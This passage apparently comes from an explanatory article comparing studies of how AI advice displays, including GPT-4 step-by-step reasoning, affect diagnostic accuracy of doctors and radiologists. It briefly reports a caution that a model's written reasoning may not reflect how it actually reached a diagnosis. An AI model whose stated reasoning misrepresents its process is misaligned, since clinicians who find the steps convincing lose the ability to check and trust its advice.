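The researchers could have avoided most of these difficulties by having GPT-4 reason once about each case and showing one group the full text and another only the final diagnosis. Both groups would then have received the same diagnoses. The study's "single diagnosis" also often came with a brief rationale, so its comparison was partly between a short explanation and a long one.

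The trial ran in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, already old by current standards. If a newer model is right on nearly all such cases, catching its mistakes matters less for average accuracy, and a display that leads people to follow it will look better. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the differential format may suit more accurate models better. They also caution that a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the diagnosis, so a radiologist who finds the steps convincing hasn't necessarily checked the model.

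### Why the rankings differ

Each of these experiments produced a ranking of displays, but the rankings depend on the task and on the people:

| | Participants | Decision | Best display tested | What differed besides the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | Mostly doctors who diagnose skin lesions | One of seven diagnoses | Seven probabilities | How much of the network's output people could see |
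| Lai and Tan | Online workers who were no better than chance | Genuine or fake | Model's answer with its accuracy | Whether people saw the answer or its accuracy |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Experienced radiologists | One diagnosis in their own words | Step-by-step reasoning | Accuracy and length of the advice |

The best display usually gave people something close to the answer they had to enter. Showing seven probabilities suited people who had to choose among seven diagnoses. The differential diagnosis did worst among the radiologists, who had to name a single disease. In a hospital, doctors often use a differential diagnosis to decide which test to order next. For that decision, a list with the right disease second could be more useful than one confident wrong answer, but nobody scored the lists for usefulness in choosing tests.

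In every case, the model was also more accurate than people working without it. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who saw its advice. A display could therefore raise people's accuracy just by making them defer more, as in the experiments that Bansal and colleagues criticised. The random heatmap is the clearest example. To test whether a display improves judgement, an experiment needs enough cases where the model is wrong to compare displays on those cases alone.

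People and models also worked from nearly the same inputs in the main experiments. The skin raters looked at the image the network classified, the online workers read the same review as the classifier, and GPT-4 received the same case descriptions and images as the radiologists. None of these people could check similar cases against facts the model lacked, so the experiments may have left out the conditions that favour showing similar cases.

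One small part of the skin-cancer study came closer to those conditions. Eleven doctors reconsidered lesions they had once examined in person, without knowing that the patients had been their own. They saw the network's seven probabilities, along with the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion, which the network did not use. Their rate of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%, and for 7 of 45 benign lesions they switched from removal to monitoring. All of them saw probabilities, so it is still unknown whether similar images would have helped them more.
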